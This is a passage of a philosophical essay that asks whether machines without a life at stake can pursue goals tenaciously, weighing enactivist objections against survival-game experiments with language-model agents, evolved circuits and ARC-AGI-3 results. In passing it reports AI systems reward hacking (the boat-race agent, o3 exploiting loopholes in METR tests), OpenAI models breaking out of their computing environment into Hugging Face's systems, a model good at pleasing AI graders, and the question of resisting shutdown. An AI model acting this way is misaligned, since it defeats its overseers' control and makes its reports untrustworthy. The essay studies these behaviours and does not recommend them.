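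Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior is hard to reconcile with a single survival instinct. It usually refused to cross the poison, but when energy was scarce, it gave some of its energy away in 83.3% of trials. A model that has learned how cautious and generous people behave could do both.

### When a stake helps and when it gets in the way

Di Paolo's robots recovered their ability to do their task, while many of the language-model agents abandoned theirs. An addition to the earlier rule for when to stop trying shows how a stake could produce both results:

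try again while *p* × *V* > *c* + *d* × *L*

The chance of success (*p*), the value of the goal (*V*) and the cost of an attempt (*c*) are as before. The new terms are *d*, the chance that the attempt destroys the system, and *L*, the value the system places on continuing to exist. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of achieving something worth 100, a 20% chance of destroying the system and no other cost. A system will go ahead if *L* is below 250 and refuse if it is above. Two equally able systems can make opposite choices because one places more value on continuing to exist.

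If an assigned task doesn't endanger the system, *d* is zero and *L* has no effect. If the task also keeps the system in existence, *V* rises, as it does for a starving person looking for food. Di Paolo's robots were similar, because evolution had selected them for finding lights and for keeping their neurons in bounds, and the same changes usually restored both. In the treasure experiment, by contrast, the task conflicted with the agent's survival.

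Giving machines something to lose would therefore not always benefit the people who assign them tasks. A rescue robot that valued its own survival might recover better from damage but refuse to enter a burning building. An opponent can also stop a machine by threatening something it values. After the warning about poison, GPT-4o turned back in most trials, but GPT-4.1 went ahead every time.

### Whether a simulated stake is real

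Enactivists have good reason to deny that any of these machines was precarious. In his lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) questions how Ashby's theory can call a variable essential if the organism can survive when that variable leaves its limits. The same problem arises for his own robots, whose neurons could go out of bounds for long periods without causing any harm beyond poor steering.

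The language-model agents disappeared when their energy ran out, but only because the program had a rule for removing them. If a programmer deleted that rule, an agent could carry on with an energy of minus 50. A starving cell dies because the processes that rebuild it have stopped, and there is no separate rule to delete. The language model behind a removed agent also remains intact on a company's servers and can be used in the next trial.

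An enactivist might judge Di Paolo's robots more generously, because their light-seeking resembles the self-maintaining habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe. As long as the light-seeking works, it usually keeps the neurons within bounds, which leaves the connections that produce it in place. When it fails, those connections begin to change and the old habit breaks down. On this view the habit was precarious, although the robot was not. But Di Paolo had set up the rule that made the connections change, and the computer would have kept running the robot even with no habits left.

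If enactivists accept the stricter answer and dismiss the simulated stake as unreal, they can't also cite the robots' recovery as evidence that self-maintenance makes a system more adaptable. They must also explain why imitation stakes changed behaviour at all. They could answer that language models get their caution from the writing of living people, which may be true, but Di Paolo's robots learned nothing from human writing and recovered with only a search and a set of limits.

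An experiment that could satisfy an enactivist would compare a machine that wears out unless it repairs itself with one that engineers keep in repair. Both would need the same planning ability, tools and assigned task. If the self-repairing machine got around more obstacles or continued for longer, its precariousness would be a plausible cause. If the two did equally well, it would be hard to argue that a machine must maintain itself to be tenacious.

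## The reply that exploiting a loophole is not pursuing a goal

An enactivist can object without waiting for someone to build a machine that repairs itself. She can accept everything researchers have observed about loopholes and still deny that the machines were pursuing goals. If the boat-race agent had no goal when it circled the lagoon for points, it can't have pursued one stubbornly. More examples of agents exploiting loopholes won't answer this reply, because it concerns what a goal is.

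### Whether the goal is only in an observer's description

People can say that water wants to run downhill without thinking that it has a goal. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, take a similar view of machine learning systems. Drawing partly on enactivism, they call the goal-directedness of these systems "more apparent than real" because the systems work within objectives that people programmed. A bacterium, by contrast, keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. Enactivists can add that a machine has no self for a goal to belong to. A cell produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas people decide which files and processors count as one AI agent.

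Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, are sympathetic to enactivism but concede more to machines. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They ask separately whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether its standard of success comes from the system itself. A program that learns to label photographs from human examples meets neither condition, since it can't tell whether a label is right without a human answer to compare it with. An autopilot does evaluate its own behaviour, by continually measuring how far it is off course, and a reinforcement learning agent evaluates whole sequences of actions by what they eventually led to. But people supply the standard in all three cases, whereas an organism's standard comes from its need to maintain itself.

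On this analysis, the boat agent had a standard, although not its own. The points changed how it steered throughout its training, whether or not anyone was watching, so they were more than part of an observer's description. Water doesn't record how far downhill it has flowed and adjust its course accordingly. Rafiee and Sutton group language models with the photograph labellers, arguing that these models imitate human text and can't evaluate their own output. This fits recent models badly, because developers now train many of them by reinforcement learning, and o3 recognized in METR's tests that its plan wasn't what the user intended.

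Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, examined the question using simulated creatures simple enough for her to know everything about how they worked. Each "animat" had at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each either on or off. Blocks fell one at a time, and the animat could move left or right to catch or avoid them. An evolutionary algorithm selected for animats that caught blocks of size 1 and avoided blocks of size 3. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had evolved perfect solutions.

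Albantakis agrees that "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" perfectly describes these animats' behaviour. But the description restates the selection rule she programmed, and doesn't show whether the goal means anything to the animat. She investigated this with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. In 7 of the 13 successful lines, signals ran only one way, from the sensors toward the motors. At least one part of such a network is unaffected by the rest, so under the theory the network scores zero and has no border of its own. The other 6 had feedback connections. In one that she analysed, two elements affected each other and formed a tiny unit with its own border, but she thinks even this is far from having goals of its own.

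Animats with and without Albantakis's kind of border did the task equally well, though enactivists would draw the border differently, since neither kind of animat produced its own parts. To get a large block to hit one of them, someone would need to know how its sensors and wiring worked, and learning whether its goal was really its own wouldn't help.

Feedback did seem useful on a harder task, where the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. This took more memory, and the animats evolved more integrated networks. Albantakis argues that such networks can behave more flexibly with fewer parts, though a one-way network could in principle do any task with enough parts and time. The structure she requires may therefore let a system do more with few parts. But engineers can build feedback into a machine without giving it a life to maintain, and the experimenter set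 the animats' objective in every case.

The argument about observers also raises a problem for living things. *Living systems*, the defence of the original autopoietic theory, contrasts two views of what makes a system self-governing. Evan Thompson, an enactivist philosopher, holds that a cell determines its own behaviour while people control a bank machine from outside. Maturana saw no such difference, because he thought the structure of every physical system determines how it changes. Pressing a button on a tape recorder, for example, triggers a change, but the recorder's own structure determines what that change will be.

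Maturana also held that a living system, in its own operation, has no inside or outside. What an animal senses and how it moves affect each other in a loop that runs through the animal and its surroundings. *Living systems* compares this loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning and doesn't point anywhere. An observer picks out one stretch of the loop, calls it the environment and describes the animal as directed toward it.

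If Maturana is right, the bacterium's goal depends on an observer as much as the boat's does. Enactivists can reply that the bacterium's membrane exists whether or not anyone observes it, but so do the points in the boat's program. To treat the two cases differently, enactivists have to say that the membrane helps keep the bacterium in existence, while the points don't do this for the boat. That is true, but it is the difference between intrinsic and derived purpose again, which doesn't involve observers.

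### Whether a loophole shows indifference

A student who pays someone else to write her essays probably doesn't care about learning to write. An enactivist can similarly argue that the boat agent never cared about the race, because an agent trying to win would have treated the targets in the lagoon as a distraction.

This is right about the race, since the boat agent was indifferent to finishing it. But an agent can be indifferent to one result and still pursue another stubbornly. The student may care a great deal about her grades, and if her first ghostwriter lets her down, she may go to a lot of trouble to find another. The boat agent was very good at collecting points.

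A sceptic could object that this answer is too easy, because any behaviour looks like successful pursuit of whatever it brings about. Even a stone could count as tenacious about staying where it is. To avoid this, we have to identify the objective without relying on the result. We can do this for the boat agent because the reward existed before training began. We could also intervene and see which changes the system compensates for. If someone moved the finish line, an agent trained on points should carry on as before. If someone removed the three targets and continued the training, it should learn to collect points elsewhere. A stone fails this test because it doesn't return to its place after someone kicks it.

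The test with the targets works only if training continues. Without further training, the finished agent might circle an empty lagoon forever, which means that much of the ability to get round obstacles belonged to the training process rather than the agent. o3, by contrast, could find new loopholes in the middle of a task, but METR gave it no reward for its scores. We therefore have to infer its objective from its behaviour and what we know of its training, which gives a critic more room to dispute what it was pursuing.

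None of this shows that the points mattered to the boat. An enactivist can define "pursuing a goal" to require that something matter to the pursuer, and by that definition the boat pursued no goal. But adopting the definition doesn't make it easier to keep the boat away from the targets.

*Desire homuncularism*, an abstract for a philosophy talk, offers a better account of what is missing. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's later view that genuine minds need parts that themselves care about something, in simpler ways. The talk compares a typical company with a volunteer club. A company that pursues only profit could be fooled with false numbers in a spreadsheet. The club's aims come from its members' various motives, so fooling the club would require fooling each member. On this view, the Go-playing program AlphaGo has a "thin" goal, and modern language models may too.

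A loophole is good evidence that a goal is thin, but a thin goal need not be weak. Thinness matters to anyone trying to stop a system, because an opponent who could feed false points to an agent still in training might keep it busy indefinitely, whereas a picture of food won't satisfy a hungry person for long. But thin goals may also be more constant. A company still pursues profit after replacing an employee, while a club's aims change as members come and go. If minds resemble clubs, they may be harder to fool than AlphaGo but also more likely to drift from any particular aim.

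The talk also predicts that an AI system that is indifferent to its goals should be easier to shut down safely, while one that really cares about them is more likely to fight for them. Boudry saw no evidence that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face resisted shutdown, but they rarely gave up. Indifference may therefore not make a system any more likely to quit while it is on.

### Whether the tenacity belongs to people

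Even if the boat agent was pursuing points, people supplied the reward, the electricity and another attempt after each failure. Someone could conclude that the tenacity was those people's. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) discusses a similar view of the Mars rovers, that a rover merely extends its engineers' agency, because its design ties it to their intentions.

One argument for this view comes from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held in 1981 that forming an intention requires thinking "I shall do this", and that no program could give a machine the necessary first-person point of view. Berkich answers that this demands too much even of people. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger might not escape if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". Baker later allowed that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without having a concept of itself. This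 doesn't prove that a rover has intentions, but it weakens one reason for ruling them out.

Suppose, though, that the tenacity does belong to the engineers and the rover together. Anyone who wants to stop the mission can then either persuade the engineers to end it or disable the rover. For most machines today, persuading the people who run them is probably easier. It also follows that we can't judge how hard a machine is to stop without considering who will restart it.

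But the machine still contributes when we count the people as well. If the engineers replaced the rover with one that couldn't steer around rocks, the mission would fail at obstacles the first rover could pass, however determined the engineers were. The mission gets part of its reach from the rover's software and much of its persistence from the people who pay for another month of driving.

People also take aims from others. The soldier with a message to carry across the river got that aim from an officer, but nobody thinks all his perseverance was the officer's. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems with people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values and the systems can't critically revise them. The comparison supports their claim that AI lacks autonomy, but it gives no reason to expect weak effort, since people can act fiercely on values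 that others imposed on them.

The people who keep a machine running don't have to be willing, either. A computer worm runs on electricity paid for by people who want to be rid of it. In that case, "people and machine together" includes people who are trying to stop the machine and may fail because it can get past their defences. So even if the tenacity is shared, it doesn't follow that anyone is in control of it.

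### Dennett's survival machine

Decades before he changed his mind, Dennett set out a thought experiment in his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to spend the intervening time frozen in a capsule. The capsule will need protection and power for centuries, and its owner can't give orders while asleep. One solution is to build a mobile robot that can house the capsule, detect danger and look for new sources of energy.

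The owner can't foresee everything the robot will meet, which may include other robots competing for the same energy. So the robot has to make its own plans and set itself goals that the owner never considered. These goals all derive from the owner's wish to wake up, but nobody restarts the robot, and it has to find its own power. The story shows that a derived purpose need not involve continuing help from people, though it doesn't prove that anyone could build such a machine.

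Dennett's essay also argues against the idea that machines and people differ in this respect. Borrowing the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes, Dennett argues that our purposes derive from natural selection much as the robot's derive from its owner. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes Dennett's view that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. If Dennett is right, a derived purpose can keep someone working for a lifetime. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled his surprise at how readily philosophers dismissed the suggestion, given that the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

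Nanay thinks biology gives the comparison less support than that. The comparison works only if natural selection can explain why we have our traits, as a programmer's design explains what a program does. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that it can't, because selection only removes individuals. Suppose a woman with a useful mutation passes it to her daughter, while the woman's brother, who lacks it, dies young. The daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her uncle had lived.

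The philosopher Karen Neander replies that selection can explain traits when changes build up over many generations. The Avida experiments seem to support her, since organisms evolved the "equals" operation only when simpler operations also earned a reward. What selection favoured early affected which traits were available later. Dennett's comparison may therefore survive this objection, although Nanay has others.

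Enactivists answer more directly that history doesn't matter. Suppose a chemist built a living bacterium from simple ingredients. It would have no ancestors and so no history of natural selection. But it would still die without sugar, so on the enactivist view sugar would be good for it from the beginning. Its purpose would come from what it does now to keep itself alive. Human beings would have purposes of their own for the same reason, however evolution had shaped them.

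This is a good answer to the claim that our purposes are only derived. But it makes the robot harder to classify, because the robot also has to find energy and avoid damage now to last. If it made its own replacement parts, it would come close to meeting the enactivist requirement while still serving the sleeper. A robot carrying enough factory-made spares would fall further short of the requirement, but it might be just as hard to stop over the four centuries.

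*Living systems* challenges the enactivist answer with the example of a candle flame. The flame lasts only while it burns, and it depends on the oxygen in the air but not on the nitrogen. Yet we don't say that it seeks oxygen or that oxygen is valuable to it. A bacterium also depends on only some parts of its surroundings, so this kind of dependence can't be enough to give it a point of view.

Enactivists can point out that the flame doesn't make its own wick and does nothing to find more air when it begins to go out. An adaptive cell, as Di Paolo describes it, moves away before its reserves run out. This difference is real, but it makes the cell's purpose depend partly on detecting trouble and responding in time, which machines can also do. The critics allow that enactivists might justify their talk of purpose in another way.

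Whatever the outcome of that dispute, enactivists can keep their distinction between two kinds of purpose. It may matter when we ask which things we can harm, or who is responsible for what a machine does. But it no longer supports a prediction about behaviour, because an enactivist who says that the boat wasn't really pursuing anything would say the same whether it gave up after one missed target or kept trying for a year.

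## The reply that open-ended obstacles require a living agent

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) accepts that getting past obstacles takes ability, but he argues that only living things can have all the ability that an unpredictable world demands. He does make a prediction about behaviour here. If he is right, reach depends partly on goal origin, because a machine whose goals come from outside would meet obstacles that no amount of searching could get it past, even though a living thing might find a way round them.

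### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger takes the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. An algorithm's small world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. Every problem in that world has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of computations that might connect the two. There may be more of these computations than any computer could check, as in chess, but they all lie within the framework the designers chose.

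Organisms live in a large world, where most problems don't come with a definition. Information is scarce, often ambiguous and sometimes misleading. A fox outside a henhouse is surrounded by things that could help it get in, such as a loose board or soft soil under the fence, and by many more that make no difference, like the colour of the roof. Before the fox can solve its problem, it has to work out which of these things are relevant.

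This is the problem of relevance, and Jaeger argues that no algorithm can solve it in general. An algorithm searches a defined set of options. Defining that set requires picking out the relevant features of the situation, which is itself a search that needs its own defined set, and so on without end.

On his account, organisms avoid the regress because their goals arise from self-production. Like the enactivists, he thinks that a cell's need to keep producing itself makes some things matter to it. Nothing matters to an algorithm in this way, because it doesn't have to do anything to persist. Anyone can store it, erase it and reload it. People therefore have to supply its target. They also have to supply its sensors and motors, whereas an organism grows its own.

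Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply similar reasoning to the uses of objects. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, has long used the example of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and the list has no natural end because further uses depend on what is nearby and what somebody is trying to achieve. Roli and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the uses beforehand, so an algorithm can't deal with them, and only organisms can take advantage of new ones.

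### What the argument predicts

If this is correct, a machine will stall when its small world leaves out the obstacle or the only way around it. It may still keep trying, like the thermostat with the stuck thermometer, and might repeat a useless action for as long as it has power. The prediction is therefore about which obstacles a machine can overcome, and someone could accept it and still expect machines to be extremely persistent.

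Jaeger accepts that algorithms beat people at chess, scheduling and long mathematical proofs, because he regards those problems as well defined. But he expects machines to do worse than people at tasks that require common sense, setting goals, coping with ambiguity or finding a new way to represent a situation.

This prediction depends on what "represents" means, however. If it means that the designers thought of the obstacle, the prediction is bold and easy to test. If it means that the machine can detect the obstacle and act on it, the prediction is almost certainly true, but equally true of organisms. People can't smell carbon monoxide, and someone asleep in a room full of it does nothing to escape, even though their life is at stake. To say something distinctive about machines, Jaeger needs a case where a machine could physically detect and use a way round an obstacle but doesn't, because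 its formal framework has no place for it.

Many of the obstacles that people use to stop computer programs, such as passwords, access permissions and spending limits, are software and so already part of a small world. An agent might therefore be very hard to contain on a network even if it could not deal with a henhouse. Jaeger thought it extremely unlikely that a general AI would run free outside the computing environment people had set up for it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did get out of theirs, whether or not they count as general AI.

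### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

Decades before language models, evolutionary algorithms had produced cases that are hard to reconcile with this argument. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip, a grid of simple logic cells that software can connect in different ways. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He allowed it 100 cells but no clock. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the signal, because each cell reacts in billionths of a second, far faster than the tones change.

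Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that specified the connections. The computer loaded it onto the chip, played the tones and scored the output. After about 3,500 generations, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly. Thompson then held individual cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Some had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well without them. They must have influenced their neighbours by some physical route that the chip's designers had not intended, perhaps through the power supply.

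Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an even stranger result in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, out of transistors. Some of the successful circuits picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them instead of generating a wave themselves. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

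The prediction fails here on the bold reading. Nothing in the software represented stray coupling between cells or radio waves from a nearby computer, but the search produced circuits that used them. Bird and Layzell's circuits had in effect acquired a new sensor, although Jaeger holds that people must provide an algorithm's sensors.

He could answer that these searches weren't purely algorithmic. The computer varied strings of bits, but the resulting circuits ran on a physical chip, and a simulation that treated each cell as a perfect logic switch could never have found the same ones. That is a good point, and it supports his view that contact with the physical world matters. He also notes that software can rearrange such chips only within limits fixed beforehand, whereas an organism builds its own body. But physical contact was enough to take the search outside its designers' framework,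 even though the circuits didn't make their own parts, had nothing at stake, and were selected for objectives the experimenters chose.

The finished circuits were less impressive than the searches that found them. Thompson's circuit worked well only near the temperatures at which it had evolved. It got worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, until he let it evolve further. Like the creatures that Sims bred, it could not find a new method by itself. Because both examples are celebrated successes, they don't show how often such a search would miss a physical effect that could have helped.

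### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a single system can work out what is relevant while it is acting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 possible colours and a set of legal actions. The player is not told which patches of colour are objects, what the rules are or what counts as winning, and gets no points for partial progress.

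A player therefore has to experiment, guess what the patches represent and what the goal is, and revise those guesses when they turn out wrong. People can solve all the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A score of 100% means the player completed every level in no more actions than the baseline.

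The figures below come from Zeng and colleagues, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
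| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | Not given |

The adaptation changed what the models could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

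Neither change gave the models any information about the games. People taking the test don't forget their reasoning after each move, so the adapted score gives the fairer comparison with them. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models with one another, and ARC Prize thinks that a future general AI should be able to succeed under it. When GPT-6 Astra could remember its reasoning between moves, the level of reasoning effort hardly mattered. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all levels in the adapted setup, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard one.

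Roli and colleagues also deny that a machine's actions arise from its own history, by which they mean a history in which an organism keeps rebuilding itself. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that "historicity of internal organization" seemed to be an obscure way of saying memory, which language models have in their training and in the text they are working on. The commenter overlooks the rebuilding, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that, for these games at least, ordinary memory was a large part of what the models had been missing.

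GPT-6 Astra also created new representations of what it had learned, which Jaeger says algorithms can't do. It invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, their positions and its planned steps. When it could also run its own code, it wrote software for the games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes. It then added rules for combat, wrote a separate program to predict how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people.

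The success also weakens the argument from regress. The models guess at a description of the game, act on it and replace it when it makes bad predictions. They can therefore start without first proving which features are relevant, a requirement that would indeed keep anyone from ever acting. Zeng and colleagues built this procedure into the software around existing models, so that each model wrote the game's rules as a program and tested it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 then reached 99% on the public games, with no change to the models. The software reran games with low scores and kept the better attempt, which inflated the total, but the gap from GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 13.3% on the same games is still very large.

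### Why the games don't settle it

A defender of Jaeger can point out that ARC-AGI-3 is still a small world. A grid of 4,096 squares in 16 colours has so many possible states that their number is 4,933 digits long, but the designers fixed all of them in advance, along with the legal actions. ARC Prize itself says the games have closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A player can't win by noticing something outside the game, such as a fault in the computer running it.

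This is a fair limit on the result, which leaves open whether a machine could find a solution outside the interface its designers gave it. But the games did require the player to discover its goal and decide which features mattered, which were supposed to be the difficult parts. If we stop counting a task as a large world whenever a machine manages it, we can no longer use the argument to predict anything.

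Some critics doubt that the games were new to the models. A commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argued that developers always beat such tests by training on large sets of similar puzzles. Such practice could explain some of the improvement, but it would not mean the models had memorized solutions, because the foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores. People also come to the test with years of experience of games and puzzles.

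In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) granted that the model builds symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar worlds, something he had spent nearly a decade urging AI researchers to work on. But he didn't know how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought the model would probably do best where someone can check the answer.

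### Random slips and permanent blind spots

A model that isn't robust may be making random slips, or it may have a permanent blind spot. Suppose it answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its errors are random slips, it will get the same question right five times in a row about 86% of the time. If instead it cannot represent what the other 3% of questions are about, it will fail those every time and get the rest right every time.

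The failures would support Jaeger's explanation only if they came from a blind spot, something the agent can't represent. An agent that detects a slip can try again and will usually succeed, but trying again doesn't help with a blind spot. The average score on a single try is 97% whether the failures are slips or blind spots, so an experimenter would have to repeat the questions to tell them apart.

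The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation found three systematic error patterns in 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing its ARC-AGI-3 games. Such errors look more like blind spots than slips, but GPT-6 Astra did well on the same test a few months later. Even a lasting blind spot needn't come from having nothing at stake. A mole, for example, has a life to maintain, but it sees poorly and would do badly with the test's coloured grids.

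### Whether borrowed relevance is enough

Another answer to the ARC-AGI-3 results is that the models learned what is relevant from people, who know what to look for because they have lives to lead. When a model guesses that a small block is the player and a gap in a wall is the exit, it may be relying on what it learned from them. On this view, machines can judge what is relevant only because living things did so first.

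This is probably right as a history of language models, but it isn't true of every machine. Thompson's circuit learned nothing from human writing, and stray physical effects became relevant to the search that produced it because they changed the score. Something similar can happen in any system that can act and measure the results, because whatever affects how well the system meets its objective is relevant to that objective, even if nothing is relevant to the system for its own sake.

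The origin of a sense of relevance also matters less than whether it works. Suppose an agent is locked in a room with 1,000 things it could try, only one of which opens the door. If it has time for 20 attempts and chooses at random, it has a 2% chance of getting out. If it can narrow the options to 100 plausible ones that include the right one, its chance rises to 20%, whether it learned what was plausible from people or from its own experience.

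Jaeger's own example supports this. He says that even a bacterium can deal with the problem of relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. But the bacterium inherited these mechanisms. It didn't work out for itself that sugar matters, and it may swim straight into a new poison that its receptors don't respond to. If an inherited sense of relevance is good enough for a bacterium, it is hard to see why a machine's sense of relevance should be inadequate merely because the machine learned it from human writing.

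Borrowed relevance fails when the right answer is something no person would consider. If the thing that opens the door is outside the 100 plausible ones, the agent that learned from people will never try it, and the agent choosing at random will do better. A machine can recover only by noticing that the plausible options have failed and widening its search. That takes feedback, which is often slow or expensive outside a computer. Living things have the same difficulty, since an animal may not fall ill until hours after eating something harmful.

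A machine can also borrow too little of the human sense of relevance to be useful, yet enough to be tenacious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Despite its poor grasp of what matters to people, such a system has a good grasp of what affects its score, which is what it needs to get round obstacles to a high score.

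### Results that would support the reply

The reply could still be right about some obstacles. The best evidence would be a machine that fails even though its sensors can detect a way round and its motors can follow it. The machine would have to fail on every attempt, despite plenty of time, memory and feedback, and developers would have to be unable to fix the problem by training it differently. Living things with no better senses or tools would have to get past the same obstacle.

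A low score on one date is poor evidence of a permanent limit, so a convincing failure would have to last through several generations of models. In the spring of 2026, results on ARC-AGI-3 might have looked like evidence of such a limit. People could solve all the games, while ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the best models of the time.

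The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, may come closer to what Jaeger has in mind. According to Faisal, the foundation hopes to launch it in early 2027 and is aiming at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. The organizers think that frontier AI can already work through open problems once someone has formalized them, and they point to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Jaeger could accept that example, since he never expected machines to do badly at proofs.

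A lasting failure by machines on ARC-AGI-4 would show that people can do something machines can't, but not that self-production is the reason, because people also have different senses, bodies and training. To test that, researchers would need to compare a self-producing system with one that isn't. Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates a general artificial intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. A modest version of the experiment would give laboratory-built cells and a reconfigurable chip like Thompson's the same chemical sensors and feedback, and block every route to the target that either had used before. If the cells kept finding new routes and the chip kept failing, self-production would be a serious candidate for the cause.
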